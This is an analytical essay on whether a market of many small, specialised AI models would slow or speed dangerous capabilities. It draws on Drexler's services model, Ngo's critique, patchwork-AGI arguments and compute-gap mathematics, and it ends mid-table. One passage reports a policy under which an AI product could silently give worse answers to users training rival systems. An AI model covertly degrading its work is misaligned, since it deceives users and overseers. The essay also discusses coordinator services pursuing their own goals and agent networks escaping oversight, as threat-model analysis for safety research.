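# Would a market of many small AI models slow or speed the growth of dangerous capabilities?

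## The question and the terms it needs

In a small-model market, many inexpensive AI models, each suited to a narrow kind of work, share the tasks that would otherwise go to one large general model. Supporters like the low price, and they also expect such a market to make AI safer by weakening the hold of a few large companies and easing the competition between them. Critics reply that small models can combine into systems as dangerous as any large one, and that no one would be clearly responsible for the result.

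### One program, reviewed two ways

Suppose a company wants to find the security flaws in a large program it runs. It can give all the code to a frontier model, one of the strongest general models on sale. That one model reads the files and lists the flaws, and the company pays one supplier. Developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier laboratories.

Or the company can go to a small-model market. There a router, a program or model that decides which model gets a task or part of a task, sends the login code to one specialist model and the database code to another. A specialist model is trained or adapted to do one kind of task well. Their reports go to a judge, which is a model, program or person that scores outputs and so decides which answers, models or training examples to keep. This arrangement is a composed system, meaning several models, tools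 and checks working together on one task.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) made a similar comparison in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They tested 24 combinations of model and supporting software on one production program, running each twice, after an automatic scan had picked out about 150 files worth reading. GPT-5.5, which they treated as their frontier model, found an average of 86.5 confirmed security flaws per run, at about $108 a run. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller Google model, found an average of 21 at about 22 cents a run, but 21% of its reports were false or unproven, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.5.

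All the combinations together found 265 distinct flaws. The best of them, built on the model GLM-5.3, found 160 over its two runs, and 38 flaws came from one model alone. This gives some support to pooling, but Galea Curmi and Wilde ran the models separately and merged the lists afterwards, so they didn't need a router to predict which model would succeed where. The pool also included GPT-5.5 and other large models, so the total of 265 doesn't measure what small models can find.

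The study also gives some evidence of how much the other parts of a composed system matter. With a fuller prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another, Gemma found 25.5 confirmed flaws per run, up from 13, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 80. Judging was less reliable. Each model had to re-read its own reports and withdraw the bad ones, but later review found that 680 of the 1,232 reports the models explicitly rejected were correct. Poor judging can therefore discard correct findings, though the real loss here was smaller because many of those 680 reports repeated a flaw the model had reported elsewhere.

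A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it, such as finding and exploiting software flaws at scale. Attackers and owners can use the same search for flaws. Reviewing one program with its owner's consent falls well short of a dangerous capability, but searching thousands of programs and writing a working attack for each flaw would qualify.

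### Small models and where they come from

Definitions of "small" vary. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by NVIDIA researchers, counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device. In 2025 that meant most models under 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A survey from the same year, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), uses a range of 1 to 12 billion and includes some models of about 20 billion. Gemma-4-31B, with 31 billion, is too big for either definition, yet it reviewed a production program for 22 cents. Cost is therefore a more useful test than parameter count, and a small model is one cheap enough to train, adapt or run without a frontier laboratory's budget. The size that meets this test changes over time.

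An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open weights alone do not make a model fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the recipe for its training data. Open-weight models are not always small. Kimi K3 has 2.5 trillion parameters, according to Rosenblat's O'Reilly article *When Smaller Models Win* (2026). Qwen 3.8 27B, also open-weight, fits on a single consumer graphics card once compressed.

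Makers of specialists seldom start from nothing. They take a base model, a general pretrained model, and train it further. As Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, explains, pretraining a leading model takes tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while later training uses far smaller datasets on narrower subjects. The low-rank adaptation of his title, LoRA, exploits the difference. It leaves each grid of base-model parameters *W* untouched and adds a small correction:

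W′ = W + γBA

Here *B* and *A* are two thin grids of numbers that training adjusts, and γ is a scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* and *A* are each 16 numbers wide, the correction needs only about 131,000, less than 1% as many, so a developer can adapt a large base model cheaply and share the result as a small file.

VulnLLM-R is an existing specialist model for code review, small enough for a university group to train. Its training drew on four other models, one of them a frontier laboratory's closed model. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, began with a 7-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They had two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, work through each training example eight times, and used the known answers in the dataset to pick the shortest reasoning that ended correctly. Then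 they trained the small model to reproduce that reasoning. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. To teach the model to use tools, the researchers trained it again on records of OpenAI's closed model o3 at work. Inside a composed system that fetched related code on request, the model found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects.

Small developers also gain from progress they did not pay for. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better hardware, algorithms and data, so it can grow even on a fixed budget. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) presents a formal model of this growth.

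### Three arrangements under one name

"Small-model market" can mean three ways of organizing the code review, and a safety argument that holds for one may not hold for another.

In the most literal version, different companies independently build and sell specialist models. One firm trains the login checker and another the database checker, each with its own data, and the router buys from whichever firm's model scores best. If one firm's model has a blind spot, the others may not share it.

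Many specialist models are built from a shared base model, as even advocates of the "expert orchestration" proposal concede. Rosenblat describes how a hosting company can keep one base model running and load a different small adapter for each customer. The market may then list hundreds of products that all inherit the tendencies and gaps of one base model, along with the choices made by whoever trained it.

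Small models can also work under a frontier model that plans the review, assigns the routine parts and checks the results. The NVIDIA paper recommends using small models by default and calling large ones "selectively and sparingly". Rosenblat's example is Terminus-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out command-line work for a larger one. This arrangement saves money and keeps a frontier laboratory's model involved, and that model may see enough of the whole task to refuse it.

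These can overlap. For example, VulnLLM-R derives from a shared base model, but a company could still sell it as an independent specialist or have a frontier model supervise it.

### Four quantities

"Slow or speed" also needs defining. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple model, p = f(i), where *p* is performance, *i* is the money a developer spends on training computation, and *f* improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. This improvement has two effects. The access effect lowers the price of a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the performance a given sum can buy, which helps the biggest spenders too. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect dangerous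 capabilities to appear first at the developers who spend most and to reach everyone else later.

A capability's first arrival is the date when any developer first has it. Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster and spend less on safety than each would choose alone, and they can make first arrival earlier. For example, two laboratories selling code review to the same customers may each cut testing short because each expects the other to do so.

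The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first arrival and the date when developers or users on small budgets have it too. Pilz and colleagues consider this lag very important because defenders can use the time to prepare. Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones give a rough idea of its length. On the general capability index of the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag for cyber capability at six to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. The diffusion lag could be longer than these figures, because a very large open-weight model still needs expensive hardware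 and a laboratory may have had the capability in-house before it released anything. On one narrow task, a good specialist model might catch up sooner.

Another quantity is the number of actors who hold the capability. These can include defenders, such as software maintainers who use a flaw-finder to repair their code, but each additional holder might misuse the capability, leak it or lose control of it. The last quantity is how well outsiders can see and govern the capability, meaning whether a regulator or independent tester can find out that it exists, examine it, and get someone to restrict it.

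A change in the market can delay the first dangerous system but shorten the time others need to match it. In an invented country, three frontier laboratories are on course to build an AI system that can break into hospital networks unaided. If the laboratories keep their customers, the first such system arrives in month 24, and small developers match it 18 months later. If customers move to a small-model market, the laboratories earn less and train less, so the first system arrives in month 30. But by then routers, adapters and distillation are everyday tools, and small developers catch up in four months.

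| | Laboratories keep their customers | Customers move to small models |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| Diffusion lag | 18 months | 4 months |
| Small developers have it from | Month 42 | Month 34 |
| Holders in month 36 | 3 | 200 |
| An inspector's task in month 36 | Visit three known laboratories | Find 200 developers first |

The market has delayed the capability by six months but made it widely available eight months earlier. Hospitals have longer before anyone can attack them this way, but much less time to prepare once somebody can. If all the specialists worked through a single router that kept records, an inspector might see more in the market than in the laboratories, even with 200 holders.

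### The two positions

Supporters of the market argue that it would give companies less reason to race. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier companies expect the best general model to take most of the market, which gives them reason to test too little and release too soon. If a router sends each task to whichever model does it best, a small firm can win customers with one excellent specialist, so no single general model takes the whole market and power is spread more widely. Supporters also expect specialists to be easier to check, because each has a narrow job with clearer right answers and independent judges can compare suppliers in public. A user who stops trusting one model can also replace it without giving up the rest.

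Critics focus on what many small models could do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how agents with complementary skills could together reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, even if no single agent had it. There might be no clear moment when such a system reached AGI, and the "problem of many hands" would make it hard to say who was accountable. Critics add that the large laboratories would still supply the base models and the judges, and so would keep their power. Some also expect faster progress, and they can cite people who welcome it. The NVIDIA paper lists faster advances among the benefits of having more developers, and Quirke and colleagues write that orchestration "could achieve AGI earlier". Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI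 is Many, Not One*, expect deep breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Conceptual argument can show that an outcome is possible and what assumptions lie behind it, but it gives little idea of how likely or how large the effect would be. Mathematical and economic models go further by deriving results from stated assumptions, such as how far a fixed budget falls behind or when an extra competitor makes everyone less careful. These results can reverse when an assumption about costs or rewards changes.

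Experiments can measure whether a composed system beats its best single member, but only on tasks that researchers chose and could score. A field test in software security uses real programs with real flaws, so it is better evidence about a dangerous capability, though only about that one. Market observations cover both the frontier and the spread of capabilities while cheap models multiplied, but nobody can rerun that history without the cheap models to see what they changed. Law bears mainly on the fourth quantity. It can establish whom a regulator can question and whom a victim can sue, but a legal duty does not mean that anyone can trace the harm through a chain of models.

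## Arguments for and against replacing one general system with many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how many narrow AI systems could do the work of one general system. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services. At the time, much writing about advanced AI still pictured a single agent that rewrites itself, gains enormous power and pursues its own goals. Much of the current debate about small models repeats the arguments that followed the report.

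### General ability without a general agent

Services are the building blocks of Drexler's picture. Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defines a service as an AI system that delivers a limited result for some task, using limited resources in limited time. Translation is the standard example. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends when the text is translated, so it doesn't need to plan months ahead.

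Together, the services have general ability because one of them develops new services, although no single service covers every task. When someone brings a task that no existing service can do, the development service trains a new system for it or combines existing ones. Drexler intends "comprehensive" to claim as much as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence."

He argues in a similar way that progress will be rapid. He assumes that advances in AI will let developers gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including those that make up AI research, such as proposing, building and testing designs. Advances in AI will therefore speed up AI research, and the results will speed it up further. This feedback happens through tools used across the industry, without any system having to modify itself. In 2019 he cited programs that already searched for better network designs, although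 people still had to define the set of designs to search.

Drexler's reasons for thinking services safer are mostly familiar from ordinary engineering. Developers can finish a product and test it before release, whereas a self-modifying agent may change after the test. They can also have independent systems criticize one another's proposals, and limit what information each component has and how long it retains it. He writes that a component under pressure to do one job efficiently would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He also doubts there would be much demand for a general agent once services could do everything it could.

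Replacing one general system with many services would not make powerful AI arrive later. Drexler thinks basic research can run fast with very little human intervention, because its results don't need to act on the world directly. The change also might not spread power, since a single company could own every service. Many independent groups could share the work, but Drexler warns that steep progress driven by private tools could open wide gaps between competitors and leave one leader with the strongest capabilities. Anyone who favors a market of small models as a way to delay powerful AI or weaken the big laboratories needs a further argument.

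The 2019 report also warned that AI services would "lower barriers to the development of AGI", that they could help people who mean harm, and that linked services might begin to behave like an agent nobody had intended. Looking back after the release of GPT-4, Drexler wrote in stronger terms that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services. He expected the main threat to come from careless, malicious or power-hungry people.

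### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that services will probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he doubts that services can be both safe and competitive, because it is hard to ensure that every powerful service is safe, and hard to combine weak services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

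His example of a task that is hard to divide among services is writing his own essay. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how one service would hold that impression while another did the writing. He adds that people who insist on understanding every part of a system and how all the parts connect give up designs that training might find without them. End-to-end training, in which one system learns a whole task from input to output, was already beating designs that people had divided by hand. Shah makes the same objection and expects a unified agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone can build one.

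The danger of powerful services is clearest in one that coordinates all the others. To direct them on any task, it would need a broad understanding of the world and a long time to carry out its plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them. Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. When a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategy, the owners have no reason to keep that executive, and they may give the system an open-ended aim such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous.

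The dilemma is easier to test if we treat a service's strength as a single number. Let *S* be the greatest strength at which developers can still make a service safe, and let *C* be the least strength at which a set of services can compete with a unified agent. Ngo is right that there is no good choice if *C* is greater than *S*, but if *C* is smaller, any strength between the two is both safe and competitive. Ngo gives reasons to expect a high *C* and a low *S* but doesn't show which is larger. The answer probably varies with the task, since a code review divides naturally into files but an essay about a difficult idea may not divide at all.

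The best reply is that a system's strength has several dimensions, including its knowledge and its freedom to act. Drexler's translator has superhuman knowledge and almost no freedom to act. A specialist model that checks login code could have more knowledge of its subject than any human expert, yet have access only to the files it receives, keep no memory of them and have no network connection. Developers can make such a service safer by limiting its memory, tools and running time without reducing its skill. Even a general model can do one of these narrow jobs. Drexler wrote in *AI Prospects* in 2025 that in the emerging AI ecosystem "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

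This reply is weakest for the coordinator, whose job requires memory, long plans and authority over other systems. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into limited services too, which brings back the question of whether the divided version can compete. Drexler also argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy, so leaders who can choose among excellent options have little reason to give up the choice. This is plausible for a government planning its budget, but less so for defenders who have minutes to respond to a cyberattack.

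The reply also covers only systems that act against their users' wishes. A service that turns a known software flaw into a working attack can be narrow and obedient and still be dangerous if an attacker uses it. Better coordination makes this problem worse, because any technique that lowers *C* lets weaker and cheaper models do the same work. The progress that would answer Ngo could therefore also shorten the diffusion lag for dangerous capabilities.

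Events since 2019 have supported each side on a different point. A single network trained on a wide range of text can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, much as Ngo and Shah's view of training would suggest. Drexler has since granted that language models significantly weaken his claim that a general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. But companies mostly sell these models as services. In *Import AI 441* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler with predicting before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services.

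Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that scaling up one model is not the only path to AGI. They look for a theoretical advantage in composed systems, comparing a single learner with systems that range from a simple router to networks of agents. They appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when we average over every possible problem. The theorem doesn't favor composed systems by itself, because a router with its specialists also counts as a learning method. The problems people care about are also a small and orderly part of all possible problems, so Liao and colleagues limit their aim to AGI in the human world.

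### Judges and routers as a market

Drexler described what AI services could do but left open who would own them. Quirke and colleagues add a market for these services. In their "expert orchestration" proposal, a series of economic steps leads to a safety benefit.

One judge might score models for factual accuracy, another for legality and another for bias. Routers then use these scores to decide which model gets each request. A router can predict from the request alone which model will answer best, or it can collect several answers and let a judge choose. A cheaper method, the cascade, tries one model at a time and stops at the first answer that passes a judge's threshold.

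At present, a specialist model may be better at its one task and still fail to sell, because using it means another subscription, another interface and remembering when to use it. A single general model is easier, and Quirke and colleagues think this convenience protects the large companies as much as the cost of training does. Orchestration puts every model behind one interface and chooses among them automatically. Small developers could also use public rankings by field to see how their models compare. Once specialists can sell, the race to build the best general model should ease.

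Six of the paper's ten authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that sells model routing, so the paper is partly an argument for their own product. It also cites Martian as its source for the claim that competition favors rapid capability gains over careful safety work. The argument may still be right, but the authors' confidence that routing companies have incentives "naturally aligned with safety and transparency" deserves little weight.

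The last step is the weakest, because orchestration would reduce the reward for having the best general model but would also make customers quicker to leave. With a router, a company that now stays with a slightly worse model out of habit would switch on the day a rival scored higher. Quirke and colleagues welcome this because developers would have to keep earning their position. But developers might also be more afraid to delay a release by a month for testing. The proposal contains no model of how the smaller reward and the faster switching would balance.

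The judges raise a different difficulty. Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right almost 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the panel is no more accurate than a single judge. The accuracy of a panel adapted from one base model could fall anywhere between these figures, regardless of how many companies sell the judges.

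Quirke and colleagues also mention that a few companies might dominate the specialist market, especially if orchestration becomes centralized or is built into frontier systems. Whoever controlled a router that handled most requests could decide which developers got customers, and would then hold much of the power the market was supposed to disperse.

Supporters of a small-model market accept that many specialist models will derive from shared base models, but they think this strengthens their case because orchestration gets more value out of those models. That is a fair point about performance, but it doesn't help the argument about power, since the developers of base models stay important. Supporters also expect that orchestration could reach AGI earlier, provided AGI does not emerge suddenly from one general system, and they hope that safeguards developed now would be ready in time. By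 their own account, then, a small-model market might lead to very powerful AI sooner.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's model as a precedent and draw a warning from it. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general ability may appear in a group of agents before any one of them has it. A successful market of small models might turn into such a group without anyone planning it.

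On this argument, a frontier model costs more than its extra quality is worth for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. That creates demand for specialized models and for software to direct them. Shared standards, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools and data, make it easier to join agents together. As the cost of connecting them falls, more agents exchange more work, until the network as a whole amounts to AGI. This happens later if deploying agents stays expensive, but if standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

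Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report that several agents produce together and none could produce alone. One agent plans the work and assigns it to the others. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyze the trends. The planner then writes the summary.

This is a good example of division of labor, but weaker evidence for collective general intelligence. The agents differ largely in their tools, and one capable model that could search and run code might write the whole report. Someone also designed this arrangement, while the paper raises more concern about systems that nobody designed, because deliberate builders would have the chance to include safeguards.

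The hypothesis is also more plausible if single models remain uneven. Tomašev and colleagues cite, as a sign of this unevenness, a finding that most models could handle only software tasks under three hours long, but models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As each model fills its own gaps, the group adds less, and a single system may become general first. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a group also improves when its members do.

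A patchwork system could appear gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) supports the sudden version with a mathematical model. Agents that share a codebase or a task queue get in one another's way when they all do the same thing, so they gain by taking different roles. In the model, an operator can produce system-wide coordination by improving only the routing, the protocols or the clarity of communication. Because the agents themselves don't change, tests of individual agents would miss the new capability. The model also lends some support to Ngo, because crude agents in the model can sustain the roles of coder and reviewer but not a whole organization.

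Drexler is less worried about surprises. He argues that small successes and failures usually come before large ones, just as low-power nuclear chain reactions came before nuclear explosions. Groups of agents would presumably do modest unexpected things before alarming ones. These early signs help only if someone is watching the whole group. In a market where one company supplies the router and fifty others supply the models, each may see only its own part of the group's behavior.

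A group of specialized models could have a dangerous capability without having general intelligence. To break into a hospital's network, for example, an attacker needs to find a flaw, write the attack and avoid detection. Three specialized models that together covered those steps would be enough. The patchwork argument is stronger for particular dangerous capabilities than for AGI because the group needs far fewer skills.

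The largest developers can combine models too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the hypothesis to groups of general agents that together form a superintelligence, coordinated perhaps through an economy of agents or by central direction. Such agents would probably come from frontier laboratories at first, so better methods of combining models might make the most capable systems more capable, as well as help small developers get closer to them.

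### Diversity and the concentration of power

Singer and Garzino Demo hope that AI will surpass human intellect, and they see variety as a way to get there. They argue that a diverse group explores more possible solutions and keeps working on unpopular ideas for longer. They give the example of peptic ulcers, where an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause and research on the idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters carried on, and by 1984 there was strong evidence that bacteria were responsible. A uniform community might have abandoned the correct explanation permanently.

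They also rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers. The theorem assumes that whenever the group is stuck on a solution that isn't the best, at least one member can find an improvement. That may hold for agents with different training data and designs. It is less likely to hold for a single model playing several parts, because a model that criticizes its own work has the same gaps that caused the error. Singer and Garzino Demo make the same criticism of "mixture of experts" models, whose internal experts train together and share blind spots.

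Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one base model may coordinate more easily and have fewer conflicting aims. Specialists built on one base might therefore work together smoothly but make few of the discoveries that Singer and Garzino Demo expect, and the market's judges would be worse at catching errors. A market of truly different models would have better judges, but it might also reach new capabilities sooner, including dangerous ones.

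Another argument for many services is political. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that safety has become a reason for letting a handful of companies decide who may work on frontier AI. He gives the example of a 2026 Anthropic policy under which one of the company's products could silently give worse answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he thinks this is a reason to let more outside researchers study it, because safety depends on people finding and correcting mistakes.

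He proposes an open research commons rather than a market of small models. Public and philanthropic money would support it, and it would have state-of-the-art models and frontier-scale computing power. He says training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest laboratories. If he is right about the cost of independence, thousands of small developers could win customers from the laboratories and still have no say in what happens at the frontier.

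Companies that sell specialized models tend to stress how well they fit local needs. Noeri, an AI company that Clark quotes, wants "many small, specialized intelligences, each tuned to a place, a people or a problem". That fit may be a good reason to buy a specialized model, but it has little bearing on who controls the strongest AI models.

"Concentration of power" can refer to a few companies' share of sales, to their control over frontier research, or to the small number of people able to do great harm. A small-model market would probably reduce these companies' share of sales. It would have less effect on their control of research, and it would increase the number of people able to do great harm, which most people want to keep small. Drexler sees a use for both centralizing and dividing capabilities, since centralized capabilities are easier to control from the center, while dividing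 complementary capabilities between institutions makes the institutions depend on one another and lets each see the others' work.

### Which services come first

Drexler relies mainly on preparation to protect against dangerous agents. If powerful services exist before powerful agents do, governments and companies can use them to design defenses, test these in mock attacks and put them in place. In the discussion below Shah's summary, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked where the time for this would come from, since someone could combine the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they existed.

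Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that such an agent would not be much more capable than the services everyone else already had, though he didn't fully agree. Dai concluded that Drexler must be assuming that agents need some conceptual breakthrough that services do not. Shah agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

Dai also worried that the services most important for safety might arrive late, because they may depend on many simpler ones, and that it would be hard to restrict access to the simpler ones in the meantime. In software security, for example, finding a flaw is a narrow task, and a program can often check the result. Repairing it in thousands of hospitals takes testing, scheduling and staff who can keep old equipment running. A market of small models might therefore make flaw-finding tools widely available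 long before hospitals could repair the flaws.

But defensive tools could also arrive before attack tools, because software owners can search their own code before they release it and can see files that attackers cannot. We can't determine which effect is larger by reasoning about services in general, just as we can't determine that way whether *C* is above or below *S* for a given task. Good repair tools might reach hospitals a year before cheap attack tools reach criminals, or a year after, and either outcome would be consistent with both Drexler's account of services and the patchwork hypothesis.

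## Mathematical models of how far small developers fall behind

Small developers and frontier laboratories both gain from cheaper chips and better training methods, but the laboratories also raise their spending. Researchers at MIT have built simple mathematical models in which whether the laboratories' lead lasts depends on the measure of capability. The same approach gives separate dates for when a dangerous capability first arrives and when small developers get it.

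### Why a lead can grow and then shrink

In their "meek models" argument, Gundlach and colleagues compare a frontier laboratory with a developer whose training budget stays at $1,000. Both begin with the same effective compute, C₀. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms then multiply the effective compute of both by the same factor each year. Call this factor shared progress, *s*. The laboratory also multiplies its spending by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years they have:

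Small developer: C₀ × sᵗ

Frontier laboratory: C₀ × (s × g)ᵗ

Gundlach and colleagues take their rates from past trends. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and algorithms make each computation 2.8 times as effective, so *s* is about 3.9. The laboratory's investment also grows about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective computation grows 14-fold.

They measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls as effective compute *C* rises, in a pattern called a scaling law:

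L(C) = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is a floor that exists because nobody can predict text perfectly, *A* is a constant, and α, about 0.155, controls how fast loss approaches the floor. Subtracting the laboratory's loss from the small developer's gives the gap:

ΔL = A(C₀sᵗ)^(−α) − A(C₀(sg)ᵗ)^(−α)

The gap starts at zero and opens because the laboratory's loss falls faster, but the laboratory soon nears the floor and has little left to gain, while the small developer is still improving. With the paper's values, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 by year 10 and 0.01 by year 20. In year 10 the laboratory is spending some $340 million to stay 0.09 ahead of a $1,000 model. By year 20 it would have to spend about $110 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy, so its investment would have to slow long before then. Gundlach and colleagues found that a slowdown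 or halt after five years would make little difference to the gap, because by then extra spending lowers the loss so little.

The peak comes at

t* = ln[ln(sg) / ln s] / (α ln g)

so a smaller α delays it. With the exponent from an older scaling law, 0.057, the laboratory's lead keeps growing for about ten years.

People who only want to run a model can catch up faster than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the effective size of the model available at a fixed price per token grows ninefold each year, and that is the slowest of the price trends they considered. But users can never run a better model than the best one someone is willing to supply.

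Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models in a fixed price range had closed much of the gap with the best models on a standard test, but the gap for models with a fixed number of parameters seemed to be holding steady or growing.

### Which measures converge

A small gap in loss can correspond to a large difference in what models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that laboratories should compare their models by loss, and published OpenAI's record. According to overfeed.news's summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test text, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The difference of 0.15 is smaller than the peak gap in the meek-models formula, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different texts.

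Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the general capability of open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss still rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models. A formula for loss may therefore miss a large part of the progress.

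Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask when the meek-models argument holds for other measures. They write P(C) for performance at effective compute *C*, and assume that P changes smoothly and never falls as compute rises. They call a measure "meek" if, for any growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

On some measures, a developer whose compute grows more slowly eventually performs as well as one whose compute grows faster. The paper calls every other measure "mighty".

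One of their theorems is that a measure P is meek if P(C) can never exceed some value M, as with any test scored from 0 to 100%. Both developers' effective compute grows without end, so both approach the same ceiling, and the laboratory gets close to it sooner.

The other theorem covers measures without an upper limit. It requires regular growth, meaning that the slope of P plotted against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. Such a measure is meek if and only if

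P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The function log log C grows so slowly that squaring a compute budget, from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations, adds only 0.69 to it. It marks the boundary between measures on which the gap eventually closes and those on which it keeps widening. Taking one logarithm turns exponential growth in compute into straight-line growth, at rate log b for the laboratory and log a for the small developer. The ratio of the two lines settles at log b / log a, and taking another logarithm turns that ratio into a fixed difference. If the laboratory's compute grows 12-fold a year and the small developer's grows 4-fold, the difference settles at about 0.58. Even on a measure that grows only as fast as log C, the gap widens every year. Useful measures without a ceiling usually grow at least that fast, so in practice whether the gap closes depends mainly on whether the measure has a ceiling.

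The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task has *n* steps and a model fails each step with probability ε, independently. Its chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which cannot exceed 100%. But the longest task it can finish with probability *q* is

n = log q / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log q / ε

and this grows without limit as errors get rarer. The error rates below are invented.

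| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer's error per step | 2% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory's error per step | 1% | 0.02% |
| Success on a ten-step task | 81.7% against 90.4% | 99.0% against 99.8% |
| Longest task at 50% reliability | 34 against 69 steps | 693 against 3,465 steps |

The laboratory's lead on the ten-step task shrinks from about 9 percentage points to less than 1, but its lead in task length grows from 35 steps to almost 2,800.

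Fogelson and colleagues drew the same contrast with data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assumed that this length doubles every seven months at the frontier, and that from GPT-4's release in 2023 a fixed-budget developer follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. Under these assumptions, the gap in success rates on a one-hour task would peak at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and fall below 3 points by early 2033, when the gap in task length would be about 14,000 hours of human work. They offer these curves as an illustration, and seven years of steady doubling is a strong assumption.

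Reliability can also be either kind of measure. Under the scaling law above, halving a small error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A laboratory whose training compute grows 12-fold a year can do that every 1.8 years, while a developer at 4-fold growth needs 3.2 years. A user who is satisfied with 99% success will eventually stop noticing the difference between their models, but one who needs a million steps in a row to go right will keep noticing it.

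### First arrival and spread in a worked example

If a capability appears once effective compute reaches *K* times its starting level, the dates are easy to calculate:

First arrival = ln K / ln(s × g)

Small developer's date = ln K / ln s

Suppose shared progress increases every developer's effective compute 4x a year, and a frontier laboratory's investment grows 3x a year. These rates are close to the 3.8x and 3.0x that Fogelson and colleagues use. The laboratory's effective compute then grows 12x a year. A capability it reaches in year 5 needs 12⁵, or about 250,000, times the starting compute, and a developer with a fixed budget reaches that level in about year 9.

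A small-model market could take customers from the laboratories and slow the growth of their investment to 2x. It could also bring in many more people who experiment with AI and publish what they find, which might raise shared progress to 5x.

| | Shared progress | Investment growth | First arrival | Small developer's date | Diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4x | 3x | Year 5.0 | Year 9.0 | 4.0 years |
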